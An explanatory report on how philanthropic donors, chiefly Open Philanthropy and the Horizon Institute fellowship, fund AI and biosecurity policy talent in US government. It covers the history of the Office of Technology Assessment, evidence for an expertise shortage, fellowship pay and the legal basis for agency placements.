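# Philanthropic Funding of AI and Biosecurity Policy Talent

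## What policy talent funding is and how it began

Policy talent funding is grant money that helps people train for, enter or stay in public policy work. It pays for a person's time and training rather than for a study or a campaign, and that person then usually works for someone other than the funder. Since 2019, a few American donors have put large sums into policy talent in artificial intelligence and biosecurity (protection against dangerous biological agents, natural or engineered). They are concerned about global catastrophic risk, the risk of an event that does serious harm worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over advanced AI. They expect governments to face many decisions that affect this risk, and officials to make better decisions when they have better technical advice.

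The best-known instrument is the policy fellowship, a paid, fixed-term placement in a government office, legislature or think tank. An outside body usually pays the salary, while the host organisation, where the fellow works, directs the work. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that trains and places AI and biotechnology fellows, offers placements of up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

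Grants in this area come in four main kinds. Placement grants cover a fellow's salary at a host organisation. Scholarships and career-transition grants help individuals study for a relevant degree or support themselves while they move into policy from another profession. Other grants fund short training courses, which let people try the subject before they commit to it. For example, Horizon ran a weekend in Washington with Brown University's Pandemic Center for people considering biosecurity careers, according to its co-founder in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Grants to think tanks pay for policy research and for the on-the-job training of researchers, some of whom leave for government. Any total for "policy talent" therefore depends heavily on how much of a think tank's budget one counts.

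### Why AI and biotechnology go together

Donors group AI and biosecurity together because of how much harm they think either technology could do, although AI engineers and virologists have little professional overlap. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, invited applications for its first policy fellowship in 2021 because it believed that both technologies could profoundly shape society and that US policy would shape both technologies. It now runs the two subjects from one division for global catastrophic risks. In a 2026 recruitment notice, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, its staff said they consider it their responsibility if money could prevent a catastrophe from AI or biotechnology and nobody spends it.

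The subjects also overlap, since someone might use AI to help make a biological weapon, and Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team focuses on deliberate misuse of biotechnology and AI. There is probably a practical reason too. The training that Open Philanthropy planned in 2021 covered policy writing, how federal institutions work and how to find a host, which a biologist new to Washington needs to learn as much as a programmer does.

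### The older fellowships

Outside organizations were placing professionals in Congress long before these donors became involved. The American Political Science Association (APSA) began its Congressional Fellowship Program in 1953 and counts more than 2,200 alumni. In spring 1973, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health philanthropy, set up a version for health professionals with APSA and the Institute of Medicine, according to RWJF Health Policy Fellows' *Early History*. The foundation still funds the program, and the institute, now called the National Academy of Medicine, still runs it. The program has stayed small, with just over 300 fellows since 1973, or about six a year, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Robert Wood Johnson Foundation Health Policy Fellows*.

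The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) started its fellowship program in the same year with seven fellows on Capitol Hill, according to STPF Alumni's *Who We Are*. The program grew much faster, and AAAS's *Program History* lists 281 fellows in the class of 2024–25, on yearlong assignments in the federal government. They come from many disciplines, and AAAS does not limit the program to technologies that might cause a catastrophe.

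TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in congressional offices, is the closest predecessor of the AI fellowships. Its founder, Travis Moore, had spent six years on the staff of a Democratic House member and felt "increasingly underwater" as technology questions came up, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*. He copied the Robert Wood Johnson model. When he asked people about the idea in 2013 and 2014, Washington liked it, but most people in the technology industry doubted that anyone would give up a high salary to work in Congress. TechCongress had placed 140 people before its 2026 class, which has 15 members according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* and 16 according to Roll Call. Moore says that two-thirds of its graduates move into public service and nonprofit organisations. That figure is encouraging, but it combines government jobs with jobs at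 charities and campaign groups, so it doesn't show how many people stayed in government.

When Open Philanthropy designed its own fellowship, it named AAAS and TechCongress as partly analogous successes, along with the Scoville Fellowship, which places recent graduates in peace and security organisations. It also cited demand for AAAS and TechCongress fellows as evidence that hosts would want its own. In 2019, 100 offices had shown interest in 30 AAAS congressional fellows, and in 2020 TechCongress had received seven offers for each fellow. These numbers are better evidence that placements are easy to find than that offices are short of expertise, because an office that pays nothing for a fellow has little reason to turn one down.

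### The Georgetown think tank

The new donors made their first large commitment in January 2019, when Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to Georgetown University for a new think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, announced it on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019). CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

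Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* is the clearest early statement of the case for this kind of funding. If AI research kept advancing quickly, the reasoning went, demands for government action would become more frequent. Such action could do much good or much harm, depending on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. A donor therefore could not sensibly choose a policy and fund its promotion, but could fund better advice for whoever made the decision later. One of the centre's stated goals was therefore to prepare staff, students and affiliates for important posts in the policy community.

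Besides technical literacy, Open Philanthropy hoped for a policymaking apparatus that "internalizes concern" about accidents and arms races. It praised Matheny as unusually attentive to such risks, and argued that national security officials often pursued technological superiority at the expense of safety. From the start, then, its case was that officials should both know more about AI and worry more about certain outcomes. Almost nobody objects to the first aim, but the second is a view about policy. Whether a programme supplies neutral expertise or a particular outlook depends on which of the two it selects for.

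Open Philanthropy recommended a further $8 million in January 2021. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records another $38.92 million over three years, though CSET put this later increase at $42 million. CSET also reported total funding of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. The three recorded grants add up to $101.9 million, so the total exceeds $100 million with either figure. Other foundations gave much less. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*, for example, lists $2 million for work on AI and cybersecurity.

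By the time of that increase, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff. Former employees had moved to the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress, and some current staff were serving as fellows in the legislative and executive branches. The centre was already a route into government, though many of its founding team had come from government.

### From a trial fellowship to Horizon

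The fellowship programme grew out of a hiring problem at the Georgetown centre. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, led its research on the AI workforce and helped recruit its staff. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that many applicants knew the technology well but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He tried to advise the technical candidates but found very few programmes to send them to.

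Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity for one, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a fellowship on a trial basis. Applications closed in September 2021. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 in grants to the first cohort of fellows and some of their hosts.

The cohort had 15 members, ten working on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks, including the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment and the Georgetown centre itself. Three went to executive agencies and two to the Senate. The programme therefore began by placing only a third of its members in government, although people commonly describe it as placing experts there.

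The biographies Open Philanthropy published show that the fellows had varied backgrounds. Max Katz, an astrophysicist who had worked for the chipmaker Nvidia, joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich to work on technology and energy and to support the Senate AI Caucus. He was the kind of fellow the programme was designed for. Jess Rogers, who went to the Pentagon's policy office, was a nonproliferation lawyer who had worked at the State Department. Joseph Keller had been an AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation and had then handled relations with Congress for the American Psychological Association. Open Philanthropy had expected most fellows to lack policy experience, but several already had some, and it is harder to say what the fellowship changed for them.

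Zwetsloot had always planned to turn the project into a separate organisation. The Horizon Institute for Public Service launched in 2022 with grants from Open Philanthropy and the expectation that it would find other donors. It has grown steadily. Its early 2026 job notice, *Senior Program Associate*, lists more than 80 fellows placed since 2022 and another 35 in training or placement for 2026, its largest cohort so far. The 2026 cohort is about an eighth the size of a single year's class at AAAS, but Horizon concentrates its fellows on a few technologies.

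### Who pays now

Coefficient Giving remains the central funder. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and their foundation, Good Ventures, pays many of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving put its US AI policy grants under Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Watney wrote in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) that philanthropy should ensure there are "thoughtful people in the room to debate the tradeoffs", which is close to the argument for the Georgetown grant seven years earlier.

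Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommends Horizon to donors. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, it bases its case on a gap between technical experts and government, and adds that better-informed officials could avoid both too much and too little regulation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also lists the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation among Horizon's supporters. Technology companies have helped pay for AI fellows in Congress through AAAS, and a philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has helped pay for staff in the White House science office.

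Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, gives a rough breakdown of Horizon's funding. It shows $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another 46% came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which both manage accounts for other donors. The filings don't identify those donors, so the share from Moskovitz and Tuna could be larger than 39%. Horizon has more than one funder, but it is hard to tell from outside how much it still depends on its first.

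### The theory of change

A theory of change is the chain of causes by which a funder expects a grant to produce its intended result. For policy talent funding, that chain has six steps, and a grant succeeds only if all six occur.

1. Grant. A donor pays for a person's training, salary or move into policy, or funds an organisation that provides these things.

2. Recruit. The money brings in someone with expertise in AI or biotechnology who would otherwise have done something else. The share of an outcome that would not have happened without the programme is its additionality. A grant to someone already on the way into government has little of it.

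3. Placement. A host organisation accepts the recruit and assigns work that bears on the technology in question. An AI specialist who spends the year on an unrelated bill has a placement but does not advance the chain much.

4. Career. The recruit stays in or near government afterwards and reaches posts with more say. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he expected many of the benefits to be long-term. That sits awkwardly with short timelines, the view that AI able to transform society will arrive within a few years. Coefficient Giving wrote in 2026 that timelines appear to be shortening, and if so, today's junior fellows may still be junior when the important decisions come.

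5. Influence on a decision. The recruit changes the wording of a bill, a rule, a budget or the advice that reaches a senior official. This can happen during the fellowship itself: one early fellow helped to run a federal programme of free COVID tests and masks. Donors are not supposed to steer this link. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes, and it defended itself against conflict-of-interest charges in the press on the same ground, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

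6. Lower risk. The changed decision makes a global catastrophe less likely than it would have been. Influence could also push the other way. When Open Philanthropy made the Georgetown grant, it listed among its own worries that drawing attention to AI and security might bring on regulation too early and do harm.

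## Why funders see expert staff in government as a bottleneck

A grant for policy talent can only help if governments lack the people it pays for. Funders argue that they do, and their argument has four premises:

1. Governments hold powers over AI and biological risks that nobody else has.

2. Governments have too few people who understand these technologies.

3. The shortage will not correct itself.

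4. Donors can relieve it cheaply.

There is fairly strong evidence of a shortage, at least in Congress. The claim that the shortage will not correct itself is less straightforward, because Congress once employed its own technology experts and chose to stop.

### Powers that only governments have

Muehlhauser opens *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* with a study that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded when the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991. The study examined what might happen to the more than 27,000 Soviet nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, who co-wrote it, presented the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators then introduced a bill, which Carter helped draft, that paid for former Soviet states to decommission their arsenals. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Only a government could pay for the dismantling and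 negotiate it with Moscow.

Muehlhauser uses the case only to show that technology policy can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk. It is stronger evidence for the value of outside research than for the value of fellowships, since Carter presented a report and then left. But the senators' aides were already working on a similar plan when he arrived, which probably helped.

Governments have comparable powers over AI. They can license developers, restrict chip sales and write binding safety rules, and they will use some of these powers whether or not they understand AI. In June 2026, two members of the House released a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for governing the most advanced models, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. State legislators had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 by the time that article appeared.

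Companies also make many of the important decisions. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then led the Open Philanthropy-funded Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in his essay *AI Governance* (2020) that where to direct effort depends on how one expects AI to develop. If a single system far more capable than humans emerges soon through rapid self-improvement, the priority is to help the groups most likely to build it. If AI instead spreads through society as electricity did, existing institutions will do more to shape the outcome. A donor who places staff in government is assuming, at least in part, that AI will follow the broader and slower course. Placing staff in government is less risky in biosecurity, where governments fund much of the research and run the emergency response.

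### How Congress lost its technology office

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Lawmakers were worried more about the executive branch than about companies. Representative Chuck Mosher said in the House debate that the executive branch's expertise left them "constantly outmanned and outgunned". Committee chairs could request a study, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the work. For most of the office's life, Congress capped its staff at 143 or fewer, and contractors supplied further expertise.

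The office produced some 750 publications over about 23 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Its annual funding peaked at $21.3 million in fiscal 1995 (Transformer gives $22 million, or about $45 million in today's money). Congress then defunded it as part of Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government.

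Some members of Congress found the office's studies too slow for the pace of legislation, and others thought that some were biased or served only a few committees. The most damaging complaint in 1995 was that the office duplicated work that other bodies did or could do. Fellowships can help with speed, because a fellow in a senator's office can answer a question the same afternoon. But a fellow can't produce a two-year study with outside reviewers, and works for one senator rather than the whole of Congress.

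Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office by appropriating money and reappointing its boards. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to do this, but the final spending act included no money for it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has partly replaced the old office. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 it created a science and technology team with 49 analysts and a plan to reach 140, and Transformer reports that the team now has more than 100 staff. GAO's acting head, Orice Williams Brown, gave senators a list of 44 technology assessments since 2019, including those still under way. Three deal specifically with generative AI, and others cover vaccine development and the origins of pandemics (Brown, 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). Kevin Kosar, who studies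 Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full substitute for the old office.

The science team's parent agency, GAO, is also shrinking. In 2025 the House proposed a budget that would have forced GAO to cut at least 2,200 people, or 63% of its workforce, its then head, Gene Dodaro, wrote in a letter reported by MeriTalk. Dodaro warned that the cut would reverse Congress's instruction to build up its in-house science expertise. The proposal failed, ArcaMax reported, but GAO's budget has been flat since fiscal 2024 while its costs have risen. Even with the increase Brown requested for 2027, the agency would be 10.2% smaller than at the end of fiscal 2024, a loss FedScoop puts at roughly 450 positions. These figures cover the whole agency, so the science team may have done better or worse.

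People who advise congressional staff describe the same gap. Samuel Hammond, who runs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, told Transformer that aides come to him after their bosses ask for "something on AI" with no other direction. He sees a general shortage of technical talent, which is especially bad among conservatives. Hammond's organisation trains congressional staff in AI policy, so he has an interest in describing a shortage, but his account fits the staffing history well.

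### Tracing the "under 1%" figure

Founders Pledge supports its recommendation of Horizon with the statistic that less than 1% of AI PhD graduates enter government. The figure matches older results from the Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association asks North American university departments where their new PhDs went to work. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, charts these results from 2010. Government's share hit a low of 0.7% in 2021 and had risen to 2% by 2024. The chart's yearly counts imply that the share was still below 1% in 2022 but has been above it since, so the statistic is out of date.

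The counts are tiny. Subtracting the graduates who went into industry and academia from the total leaves two who entered government in 2021 and nine in 2024. No more than nine have entered government in any year since 2010. The near-tripling of government's share between 2021 and 2024 therefore amounts to seven more people in the United States and Canada combined.

So government hires very few new AI PhDs, but the percentage is only a rough measure of scarcity. The survey misses some departments, since an average of 73% of US institutions respond, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). It records only what graduates do first, so it leaves out people who later move from a company to government, which is the kind of move fellowships are meant to encourage. The percentage also depends on who counts as an AI PhD. Fortune's *AI companies court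 AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) gives 4,854 graduates with AI-relevant doctorates from US universities in 2022, while the Stanford chart has 362 for that year.

Citizenship matters even more. In 2024, 55% of new PhDs in AI software fields at American universities were nonresidents, and most federal jobs are open only to citizens. If all nine of that year's government recruits came from the other 45%, government hired roughly 4% of the graduates it could realistically hire. That share is still small, but the shortage seems to result partly from restrictions on who may apply.

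PhD hiring may also be a poor measure of how scarce expert staff are. According to Transformer, a congressional office needs enough technical literacy to know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. A former programmer or a well-read lawyer may have that, while a machine learning researcher with no legislative experience may need a year to become useful. The best evidence of scarcity would be a count of staff who can judge a technical claim for themselves.

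### The losses in biosecurity

In biosecurity, the recent problem has been losing experts more than failing to recruit them. Inside Higher Ed (2026) reported that the number of employees with science PhDs at 14 federal agencies fell by an average of 17% between 2024 and 2025. In March 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health, announced that it would cut about 10,000 jobs. A White House office for pandemic preparedness, which Congress created in 2022, had almost no staff by mid-2025.

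A spokesperson for the health department told Inside Higher Ed that the department had become bloated during the pandemic and was returning to its earlier size. She added that many of those who left had accepted voluntary departure or early retirement offers. Both points may be true, but the department loses an expert's knowledge even when the expert leaves voluntarily. The more serious limit on this evidence is that the 17% covers scientists of every kind, most of whom never worked on engineered pandemics, so the loss of biosecurity specialists could be much larger or smaller.

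It is unclear whether the cuts make placements more or less valuable for donors to fund. Each placement may matter more when fewer experts remain. But a newcomer on a one-year fellowship is a poor replacement for someone with fifteen years' experience running outbreak responses, and an administration that is cutting its scientific staff may not welcome new ones. Funding a placement also doesn't reopen a closed office or restore its former staff's authority.

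### Why the shortage persists

Pay is the most familiar explanation for the shortage of expert staff in government. The companies that employ most AI experts can offer salaries and shares that Congress cannot match. In 2024 industry hired 65% of new AI PhDs who went into industry, academia or government.

Pay can't be the whole explanation. Industry's share was 77% in 2022, and universities, which also pay less than the big AI companies, took nearly all the growth in graduates over the next two years. Horizon also does little to close the pay gap. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that most of its fellows had a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates $70,000. He did not want to attract people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. He thinks the main barrier is cultural: engineers and government hiring managers move in different professional circles and rarely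 find each other. Founders Pledge adds that federal hiring is slow and hard to navigate. If they are right, a fellowship mostly provides introductions and a way around the hiring process, which cost much less than competitive pay.

Other governments have dealt with parts of the problem. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, from the usual civil service pay limits. Germany kept its equivalent of the Office of Technology Assessment and had a parliamentary study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's launch. The shortage in Washington is therefore largely a political choice. Kosar points out that Congress can make its support agencies any size it likes, and that their cost is a negligible share of the federal budget. But few members argue for more staff, because voters tend to assume that Congress already has too many.

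The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* describes broad agreement that Congress lacks technical expertise, but disagreement about how to fix the problem. The premise that the shortage will not correct itself is a forecast about American politics. It is a reasonable one, given that Congress has gone three decades without its old technology assessment office and the GAO is now shrinking.

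### Who advises Congress in the meantime

Offices without their own experts get much of their advice from companies with an interest in the outcome. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google $16.5 million, according to the regulatory disclosures that Transformer cites. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent another $6 million. These figures cover all of the companies' lobbying, including on privacy and competition law, so the amount spent on AI was smaller.

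Lobbying makes the argument that government has too few experts more persuasive, because without a funded expert, officials often have to rely on one with a stake in the decision. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which employs plenty of people who understand chips but earns its revenue from selling them, so its advice on chip export rules is questionable. An aide with some technical training could notice what a company briefing had left out. It is unclear how often that changes a decision, and the donors who pay for the aide also have views and interests.

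### Whether donors can relieve it cheaply

Fellowships are cheap by Washington standards. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, about an eighth of the Office of Technology Assessment's peak budget. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that an equivalent office would now cost close to $100 million. The $48.5 million that the four companies spent on lobbying would cover the base salaries of about 460 Horizon fellows for a year.

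These comparisons make the fellowship look better than it should, because the old office and the fellowship provide different things. The old office sent full reports to the committees that had requested them and summaries to every member, and its staff could stay for decades. A fellow's knowledge usually benefits one office and may leave with the fellow. Zwetsloot himself says that fellowship programmes are too small to meet the need. Donors can cheaply relieve the shortage in a few dozen offices, but relieving it for Congress as a whole would cost far more.

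### Why fund people rather than policies

The case for the Georgetown grant was based on the difficulty of picking the right AI policy in advance, which Muehlhauser explained more fully in 2020. He did not know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe or give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Nor did he know whether faster AI progress would help by making societies richer and more cooperative, or hurt by leaving less time to solve safety problems. He called this uncertainty about whether an outcome would be good or bad "sign uncertainty". Specialists who had spent years on the subject also disagreed about these questions.

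Grants are much less attractive when funders are unsure whether they will help or harm. Muehlhauser gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 each. If the grant instead has a 40% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units and the cost of each doubles to $50,000. If the chance of harm equals the chance of benefit, the expected benefit is zero and the grant isn't worth making at any price.

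Open Philanthropy therefore spent much of its early money on research into which goals were worth pursuing, advice for governments and companies, and field-building, which means funding that enlarges or improves the group of people working on a problem. The field-building included scholarships and career advice. Muehlhauser thought some policy goals were less uncertain than others. He favoured, for example, more work on ways to establish with high confidence that an advanced AI system will behave as intended.

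Dafoe reached a similar conclusion by asking how research has an effect. Earlier work can supply assets that help an eventual decision-maker, perhaps a general or a chief executive, to decide well. Under what he calls the product model, the asset is a written answer to a specific question. That suits vaccine research, where the funder knows in advance what a useful answer looks like. Under the field-building model, most of the value lies in the researchers' skills, contacts and reputation, and in the junior people they train. Dafoe guessed that around 80% of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than the research product.

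Dafoe's main example is the failed attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped scientists such as Leo Szilard anticipate an arms race. Yet nobody could have written a workable treaty in advance, because the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details of espionage, alliances, bomb construction and the personalities involved. Dafoe argues that it would have helped to have a range of experts who could adapt their knowledge to the situation and whom the people in power trusted. He expects AI to be even less predictable, and so to need an even wider range of expertise.

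The 80% figure is an impression, not a measurement, and it came from someone who ran a research group that trained people. It is also about research, not directly about salaries for Senate aides. The underlying point is still sound. If the important decisions are years away and their details are unknown, an adaptable person keeps more options open than a finished proposal does.

### When adaptable people are not enough

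Suppose a government must choose between two policies. One will do 100 units of good and the other 100 units of harm, but nobody yet knows which is which. A donor who campaigns for either one has an expected benefit of zero. A donor who funds an adviser to choose later, when more is known, does better only if the adviser is more likely to be right than wrong. The expected gain is 40 units if the adviser is right 70% of the time and zero if the adviser is right half the time. If the adviser is right only 40% of the time, there is an expected loss of 20 units.

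So the argument from uncertainty holds only if the people funded learn which policy is good before they have to recommend one. Technical knowledge helps, but it may not be enough. A biologist can explain how dangerous a type of experiment is without knowing whether a ban would push it into less careful laboratories abroad. A credible adviser who is wrong can also do more damage than one who is ignored.

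The 2023 debate over licensing advanced AI shows how far informed people can disagree. Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funds, circulated a licensing proposal and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). He stressed that it was not a RAND report. Jason Matheny, by then head of RAND, also recommended licensing to Congress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners", and Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought it would entrench the leading companies. All four knew the technology well, but the advice an office received on licensing would have depended on which of them it hired.

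A donor who declines to pick a policy can therefore still promote a policy view through the choice of people. Dafoe's list of assets includes a "shared perception of risks" and prestige for people with thoughtful views on AI's long-term dangers. Muehlhauser wanted to find people with a passion for making advanced AI turn out well. People who share such a concern may notice dangers that others miss, but they are also likely to make the same mistakes as one another. A donor who takes uncertainty seriously should want fellows who disagree with one another, and with the donor, about what to do. The fellows should also be quick learners, because if advanced AI arrives soon, they may have little time to adapt.

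### Whether free experts let Congress off the hook

Kosar thinks privately funded technology fellowships are broadly positive, especially when they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he asked Transformer why Congress relies on the private sector for brainpower "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Economists would call the worry behind this question crowding out, in which a gift replaces money the recipient would otherwise have spent. A committee with a free AI specialist has less reason to ask for the money to employ one. If enough committees are in that position, the shortage becomes less visible and easier to tolerate, and donors must keep paying to fill it.

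History gives this worry some support. In 1995, opponents of the Office of Technology Assessment argued that Congress could get the same help elsewhere, including from universities and the National Academies. Members who want to keep the legislative budget down could make the same argument about fellows funded by donors.

Donors are probably not the main reason that Congress employs so few technologists, however. The first AAAS fellows reached Congress just as the Office of Technology Assessment was starting up, and the office's budget grew for most of the next two decades, so free experts evidently did not stop Congress from paying for its own. After the office closed, Congress did not rebuild it in the twenty years before specialised technology fellowships arrived. Donors may still make it a little easier for Congress to keep employing so few technologists.

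Zwetsloot accepts much of the objection. He told Politico that ideally every relevant office would have its own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it, and programmes like Horizon would be "no longer necessary". He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships are not a long-term solution by themselves. This describes his aims but doesn't explain how a growing supply of free staff would lead Congress to start paying for experts itself. The most likely route is for an office to try a fellow, find the work useful and create a job. The Senate Commerce Committee did hire its AI fellow full-time, but one case isn't enough to tell how common this is.

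Programmes could test the idea by asking host offices to pay part of a fellow's salary in the second year. Some offices would refuse, and a few useful placements would end early. But an office that agreed would show that it valued the expertise enough to help pay for it.

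## How a fellowship turns a grant into a government career

A fellowship grant funds a person's work for a year or two, and someone other than the donor has to pay for the rest of a government career. Whether the grant leads to such a career depends on whom the programme picks, where that person works and whether anyone hires them afterwards.

### One cohort, from application to placement

Horizon is now choosing its 2027 cohort. Applications closed on 30 August 2026, according to a Binghamton University notice to students. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and complete a short paid work test. Horizon plans to make most of its offers by the end of November.

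Horizon generally looks for knowledge of a technology, which applicants can show through a job, coursework, research, policy writing or deep self-study. They don't need policy experience. Past fellows include historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers and data scientists.

Applicants choose one of three tracks: the executive branch, Congress or think tanks. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience and no PhD, can go only to think tanks, so they need at least one more move to reach a government job.

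Training runs from January to March 2027. It is remote and part-time, so fellows can keep their jobs while they learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos. It ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of people who work on technology policy. For fellows whose main obstacle is not knowing anyone in government, the weekend may be as useful as the lessons.

In April and May the fellows look for hosts. Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps fellows prepare for interviews, but fellows choose where to apply and the offices make the final selection. Most fellows receive several offers. The Washington Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

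This system protects the host's independence, but it gives donors little control over where their money goes. A fellow may reasonably prefer a friendly office with a good reputation to an obscure one that handles a more dangerous technology. The grant then pays for a placement that the fellow and host like but that does less to reduce catastrophic risk than the donor hoped.

Most placements start in the summer. Fellows and senior fellows serve 12 months and junior fellows serve six, and a second term is possible. The host supervises the work throughout. A fellow who applied in August 2026 and renews for a second year will finish around summer 2029.

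When the fellowship ends, the fellow needs a permanent job, which Horizon can't guarantee. Some hosts offer one. The Washington Examiner describes two fellows who received offers to continue in government. One worked at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. But an office that hosted a fellow for free may have no vacancy or no budget for a permanent hire, and a federal agency may have to put the fellow through the ordinary hiring process that the fellowship had avoided.

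### What fellows earn

Horizon raised its pay sharply for 2027 and added a senior level. In 2026 it also opened a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship for people who already have relevant experience. Ogar (2026) describes this fellowship in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*. The table gives base pay for both programmes, before stipends.

| Programme and level | Typical experience | Base pay | Where fellows work |
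|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship, junior | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | Think tanks |
| Horizon Fellowship, fellow | 3+ years, or a PhD | $130,000 | Executive branch, Congress or think tanks |
| Horizon Fellowship, senior | 12+ years | $190,000+ | Executive branch, Congress or think tanks |
| Rapid Response, fellow | 2–6+ years | $170,000–$200,000+ | Executive branch |
| Rapid Response, senior | 10–15+ years | From $250,000 | Executive branch |

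Fellows in the regular programme also receive $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 to move to Washington. A standard fellow's first year can therefore cost $153,000, not counting Horizon's spending on training and staff.

The standard salary was $105,000 in 2023 and $113,000 for the 2026 cohort, according to Opportunity Desk (2025), a website that lists fellowships. The latest one-year increase was 15%. Higher pay should attract more experienced applicants, but it also works against Zwetsloot's aim of recruiting people who would accept a government salary afterwards. If the permanent job pays much less than the fellowship did, some good fellows will leave government when the donor hopes they will stay.

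### The legal basis in federal agencies

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows in federal agencies, at least in principle, but it does not appear to cover congressional offices. Press accounts tend to trace placements in both to this law. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, wrote that it lets nonprofits pay fellows "working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government", and the Washington Examiner made the same claim about Congress.

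The Act lets certain outside employers lend their staff to a "Federal agency". The definition in Title 5 of the U.S. Code covers executive agencies, military departments, the courts and a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. It excludes the House, the Senate, their committees and their members' offices. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office has little in common with the legislative bodies already covered. Each chamber has its own rules for fellows.

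Congress passed the Act mainly to let federal, state and local governments exchange staff, and extended it to nonprofits in 1978. A nonprofit qualifies only if one of its principal functions is to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), the agency that wants the nonprofit's employee decides whether the nonprofit qualifies after reviewing its bylaws, articles of incorporation and proof of tax status.

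Under the U.S. Code, an assignment can last two years, and the head of the agency can extend it by up to two more. The agency can give the person a temporary appointment without the usual competition for federal jobs, or take them "on detail", meaning on loan from an employer who keeps paying them. The agency may reimburse that employer in full, in part or not at all, so a donor can legally cover the whole salary. Someone on detail still counts as a federal employee under conflict-of-interest law, including the criminal ban on handling matters that affect their own or their employer's finances.

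The regulations define an eligible outsider as someone who has worked for at least 90 days "in a career position" with the organisation that lends them. Horizon starts paying a full-time salary only when the placement begins, so a new fellow would not have been employed there for 90 days, let alone in a career position. This suggests that the Act alone can't account for every agency placement. It doesn't show that any placement broke the rules, because agencies have other ways of bringing in outsiders and a fellow might remain on a university's payroll.

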